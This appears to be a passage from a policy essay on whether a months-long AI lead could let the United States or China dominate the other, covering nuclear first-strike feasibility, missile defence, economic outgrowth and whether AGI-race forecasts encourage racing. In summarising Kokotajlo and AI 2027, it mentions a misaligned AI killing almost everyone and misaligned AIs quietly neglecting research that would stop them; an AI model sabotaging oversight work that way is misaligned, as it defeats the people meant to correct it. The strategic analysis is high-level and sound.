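Recent experience mostly supports the first view. Tom Davidson gives several examples in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it published a graph of how performance rose with thinking time, and the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can train their own models on the output of any model a company sells access to. They can also buy chips and robots and reverse-engineer them.

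In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter argued that leaks would nearly stop once AIs did all the research. No human would know the important secrets, so rivals would have nobody to bribe or recruit, and the leader's better AI would protect it from hackers. This seems plausible late in a takeoff, but secrets would be harder to protect at the start, when people still understand the methods. China steals a model at that early stage in *AI 2027*.

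Compute could matter more than a head start. The AI Futures Project guesses that takeoff is six times slower with a tenth of the compute. By that rule, if both countries started level and the United States needed ten months, China would need about 17 months with half as much compute and about 35 months with a fifth as much. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Chinese rival has roughly half as much compute as OpenBrain before the American president gives OpenBrain other companies' chips, and roughly a fifth as much afterward. This guess doesn't account for theft, but it suggests that merging American projects could create a two-year lead even if the countries started level. At a tenfold speedup, two years would be enough to produce the Gulf War gap.

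### What a disarming attack would require

To dominate the other, the United States or China would have to remove the other's second-strike capability. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to do this. The attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the systems that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

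Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The search covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which might detect a submarine's wake. But the defender could jam the sensors or deploy decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their navies can protect them. In a chapter of RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race, the political scientist James Fearon relays a suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China.

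Attackers have come closer to solving this problem than the list of obstacles suggests. At times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale writes that the Navy could track almost all the submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Winter-Levy accepts that the Navy had a real advantage but says this was never enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

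China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks. AI could sort through satellite images to greatly narrow the area where a truck might be, and the attacker would then bombard that area with nuclear warheads. Netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving are simple countermeasures. A country with worse AI could use them all, which matters for whether it can hold out for a few months.

Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible AI threat to nuclear command systems, and also the most uncertain. An attacker can't test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a war, so it has to test it on a model built from incomplete information. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation, because countries can arrange to retaliate without their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain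 has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

Current missile defence is far from adequate. According to Pimpale, the United States has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of a hit. Firing four at every warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to 96%, but the supply would run out after 11 warheads. A rival could also add cheap decoys, or avoid missiles by smuggling a bomb into a port.

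### How sure the attacker would have to be

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, three would survive, and the chance that none survive is only about 5%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of more than 99.96% against each weapon. Real failures would also come in groups since, according to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

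Nobody can rehearse a strike meant to destroy China's nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that even a superintelligence couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success, because thousands of uncertain steps have to work together and no real data exist to test the estimate. This is his best argument because it applies even if AI is good at finding submarines. A president whose AI reported the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon would still have to decide whether to believe the AI.

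How much certainty a president would want before attacking depends on how much damage he or she would accept. Many academic experts think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves nothing useful, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. The US government has long taken a different view, known as damage limitation, in which losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. On that view, AI could make an attack more tempting even if some of the enemy's weapons would survive it.

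Leaders may also hold back for political reasons. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it had a nuclear monopoly, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to leaders' belief that the public wouldn't tolerate an attack. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and those leaders had no reason to fear that waiting a few months would let the Soviet Union win.

### The case that deterrence could fail

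The strongest reply is that most of the obstacles to a disarming attack could be overcome with enough money. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could make such an attack affordable by the mid-2030s, even without robots or superintelligence. The attacker would build large constellations of satellites to find submarines and missile-carrying trucks, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and orbital interceptors to stop the missiles that survived. In a longer essay, Pimpale suggests that a superpower's defence budget could cover about 100,000 of these interceptors.

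Missile defence matters so much because it means the attack doesn't have to destroy every weapon. If interceptors stopped 90% of the surviving weapons in the example above, the chance that nothing got through would rise from 5% to 74%. The attacker would still face about a one-in-four risk of a nuclear explosion at home, but a government might consider attacking at those odds in desperate circumstances.

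In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender.

But this example needs a hundredfold reduction, while he predicts that AI could cut military costs tenfold. That would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. He shows that research and overheads make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two rocket companies, so eliminating both would cut costs two- to threefold. The rest would have to come from cheaper production and parts. As an example of how that could happen, he notes that a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

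His better argument is that surprise would make an attack easier. In peacetime, China and Russia keep their missile trucks in garrisons and many of their submarines in port, at known locations. An attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the rival could launch. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive within about ten minutes. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make a government more willing to consider such an attack.

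However, Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to go from a sufficient AI lead to a disarming force. If the lead were six months, the rival would have equally good AI for at least the last 18 months of that period. Its costs would then fall too, restoring the original price ratio. His argument is therefore a good reason to worry about a lead of several years, but gives little support to the claim that a lead of months would be decisive.

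A superintelligence might shorten the two to five years, especially if it could use data its government had already collected. Winter-Levy points out that a rival would certainly notice new sensors throughout the ocean, but might not notice a sudden improvement in the analysis of satellite images and intercepted signals. Such an improvement could briefly let the leader locate most of the rival's weapons without the rival knowing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think political and technical limits would still make an attack unlikely, but Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

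China could guard against this before any takeoff by keeping more submarines and missile trucks on patrol. But more patrols mean more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to fire.

### What a short lead could still decide

Nuclear deterrence protects some interests better than others. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. This is why the United States can't simply invade North Korea.

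The same logic gives much less protection to territory that a nuclear power values less than its own survival. Fearon says a lead in AI could help a country take or hold such territory, and gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific. He guesses that better targeting would mostly help defenders, because attackers must expose themselves when they move. But if China had the better AI at the right moment, a lead of months might decide a battle for Taiwan without giving China anything close to a decisive military advantage over the United States.

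### Buterin's objection: defences improve too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks *AI 2027* overstates the leader's power by assuming that no one else advances. He looks mainly at the race ending, in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He notes that the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

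He roughly estimates that cleaner air might reduce the transmission of infectious disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce it 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He is also optimistic about computer security in the long run, because software developers could use AI to find their bugs before attackers see the code. He wants people to have their own loyal AIs to protect them from manipulation.

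Buterin doesn't claim that these defences would be perfect, but they might still deter the attack if there were a good chance that it would partly fail. A few surviving missiles can deter a nuclear attack in the same way.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that nobody independent would be left to build the defences. He imagines that by 2028 in the race ending, the leading AI companies have bought or crushed their competitors, so misaligned AIs do nearly all the research and can quietly neglect any work that would stop them. He also thinks a defender six months behind would probably lose, because the better AI could think of an attack that the other hadn't foreseen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, adds in the same discussion that people often fail to build defences even when they could.

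Kokotajlo's point about consolidation is strong for his scenario, but it applies poorly to a contest between two governments with loyal AIs, because China wouldn't let OpenBrain buy its AI industry and would have strong reasons to build defences against American weapons. His point about unforeseen attacks still applies. Davidson replies that a defender six months behind should be fine if the physical systems needed for a takeover take years to build. This is probably right for drones and interceptors, but less so for hacking, where the defender may get no warning.

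Kokotajlo concedes that real events would be messier than the story, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike. He also agrees that a later takeoff would leave more time for defences. The two men therefore disagree more about whether anyone would have the time and independence to build defences than about whether defence is possible.

### Outgrowing a rival without a war

A country might not need to attack anyone. Forethought asks whether the leader in AI could simply grow until the rest of the world became economically insignificant. Under ordinary exponential growth, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of world output. After AGI, more output could pay for more AI and robots, which would do more work, so larger economies might grow faster. Davidson uses the formula

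output at time t = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. The formula eventually reaches infinity, so it can't be right near the end, but it shows how a moderate advantage could grow. Suppose two trading blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output. When the larger bloc is 90% of the way to that point, it has 86% of the total. At 99% of the way, it has 98%.

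A country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

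Forethought considers the strongest objection to be that other countries could copy the technology. Imitating a technology is easier than inventing it, and American companies would want to sell their AI abroad. A superintelligent AI from California might tell German workers how to turn their factory into a robot plant, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by American companies, which would make Americans poorer for a while. Davidson thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

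A lead of months would be decisive only if the economy grew extremely fast or if the lead lasted. If AI software stopped improving while robot factories still had years of growth ahead, the trailing countries would soon have equally good AI and could join the expansion.

A much larger economy would not by itself disarm a rival. Davidson leaves military intervention out of his analysis. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but can't force it to do much against its will. An enormous economy would still help a country afford the satellites and interceptors in Pimpale's plan. A rival that watched this happen might fight before its weapons became useless.

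### Do these forecasts encourage the race?

If both governments believe that a few months will decide everything, the leader will be afraid to pause and the follower may consider attacking. Forecasts that spread this belief could help cause the race they describe. Buterin warns that a mentality of racing to beat China becomes riskier if a single dominant AI is itself a danger. Lalwani advises governments to be careful with statements about the need to be first to a "wonder weapon".

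Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. A LawAI commentary questions whether winning the race to AGI would be worth much. It argues that the winner won't rule the world if deterrence survives, and that if AGI breaks deterrence, countries will take great risks to restore it, which will put everyone in danger whoever is ahead.

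The charge fits *Situational Awareness* better than *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner says that the United States must win and calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". His defence is that China will notice AI's importance on its own once it sees software engineers automated and AI revenue soaring. He also wants a long lead partly for safety, because a country only two months ahead would be too afraid to slow down. This concern is reasonable, but a rival has more reason to race if it sees America trying to extend its lead to two years.

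*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which racing kills almost everyone, so it is hard to read as an argument for racing. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI isn't the only way forward, and he wants international coordination to govern AGI. His group has since published a detailed plan for a treaty. Still, a reader in Beijing or Washington could accept the scenario's claim about short leads and ignore its warning about misaligned AI.

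Nobody has measured how much either text has influenced governments. As of May 2026, the US government hadn't started the national AGI project that Aschenbrenner expected, which is some evidence against a strong effect. But vivid stories may matter more in a crisis, when officials have little else to rely on. Pruet and colleagues quote retired American general Jack Shanahan, who describes decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

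Keeping quiet about a possible fast takeoff would leave governments less prepared for one and with less reason to negotiate. Forecasters could reduce the danger of a preemptive attack by saying how long each military step would take and how sure they are. A Chinese leader who thinks an American disarming force is at least two years away has time to put more submarines to sea or seek a treaty, whereas one who expects to lose within weeks may feel he has to attack now.
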